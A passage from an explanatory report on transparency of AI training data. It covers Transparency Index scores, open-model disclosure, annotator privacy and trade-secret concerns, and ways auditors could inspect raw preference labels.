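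Voluntary disclosure is also limited. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. Some of the decline may not reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

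Twenty of the indicators concern data, including where human-made data came from, what instructions workers received and how the company processed the results. In their summary of these indicators, Wan and colleagues mention neither annotator weights nor rules for conflicting labels, so a good score wouldn't guarantee that an auditor could identify them. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than others, but mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

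Open models don't necessarily come with better records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Six models from a university in Abu Dhabi may be an exception. The Emirati news agency WAM reported in *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (September 2026) that the university was releasing them with their code, training data and methodology, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the data includes human preferences or annotator codes.

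### Privacy and trade secrets

Publishing everything would harm some annotators. A person's judgements about abortion, blasphemy or same-sex marriage can reveal their religion, politics or sexuality, and replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect annotators. Suppose a developer publishes the age band, region, gender and religion of 1,000 annotators alongside their answers. With 6 age bands, 12 regions, 2 genders and 8 religions, there are 1,152 possible combinations, so many annotators would have a combination that no other annotator shares. An employer or relative who knew someone had taken part could then find all their answers.

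Developers can reduce this risk by publishing results for groups instead of individuals. With separate figures for parents and other people, outsiders could estimate the parents' weight without running their own survey. But the developer would have to merge very small groups to protect their members, which could hide the minority whose influence an auditor wants to check. The auditor would still need the raw labels to check that influence, but nobody else would need to see them.

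Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting data they paid for, since a competitor could use the raw labels to train its own reward model. This argument is much weaker for the aggregation rule, because knowing that a company took the majority vote of five annotators would save a competitor very little work. A better reason to keep the rule secret temporarily is that participants in a public consultation who knew it could exaggerate their views to sway the result, but the developer can avoid this by publishing the rule after collecting the judgements.

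For materials that should stay confidential, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a system but can't copy its parameters. A developer could do the same with raw labels by letting auditors run their own code on its computers and take away only the results. The developer would still control which files the auditors saw, and could leave out judgements it had dropped before training. If it paid annotators for each comparison, the auditors could check for missing judgements by comparing the number of payments with the number of labels.
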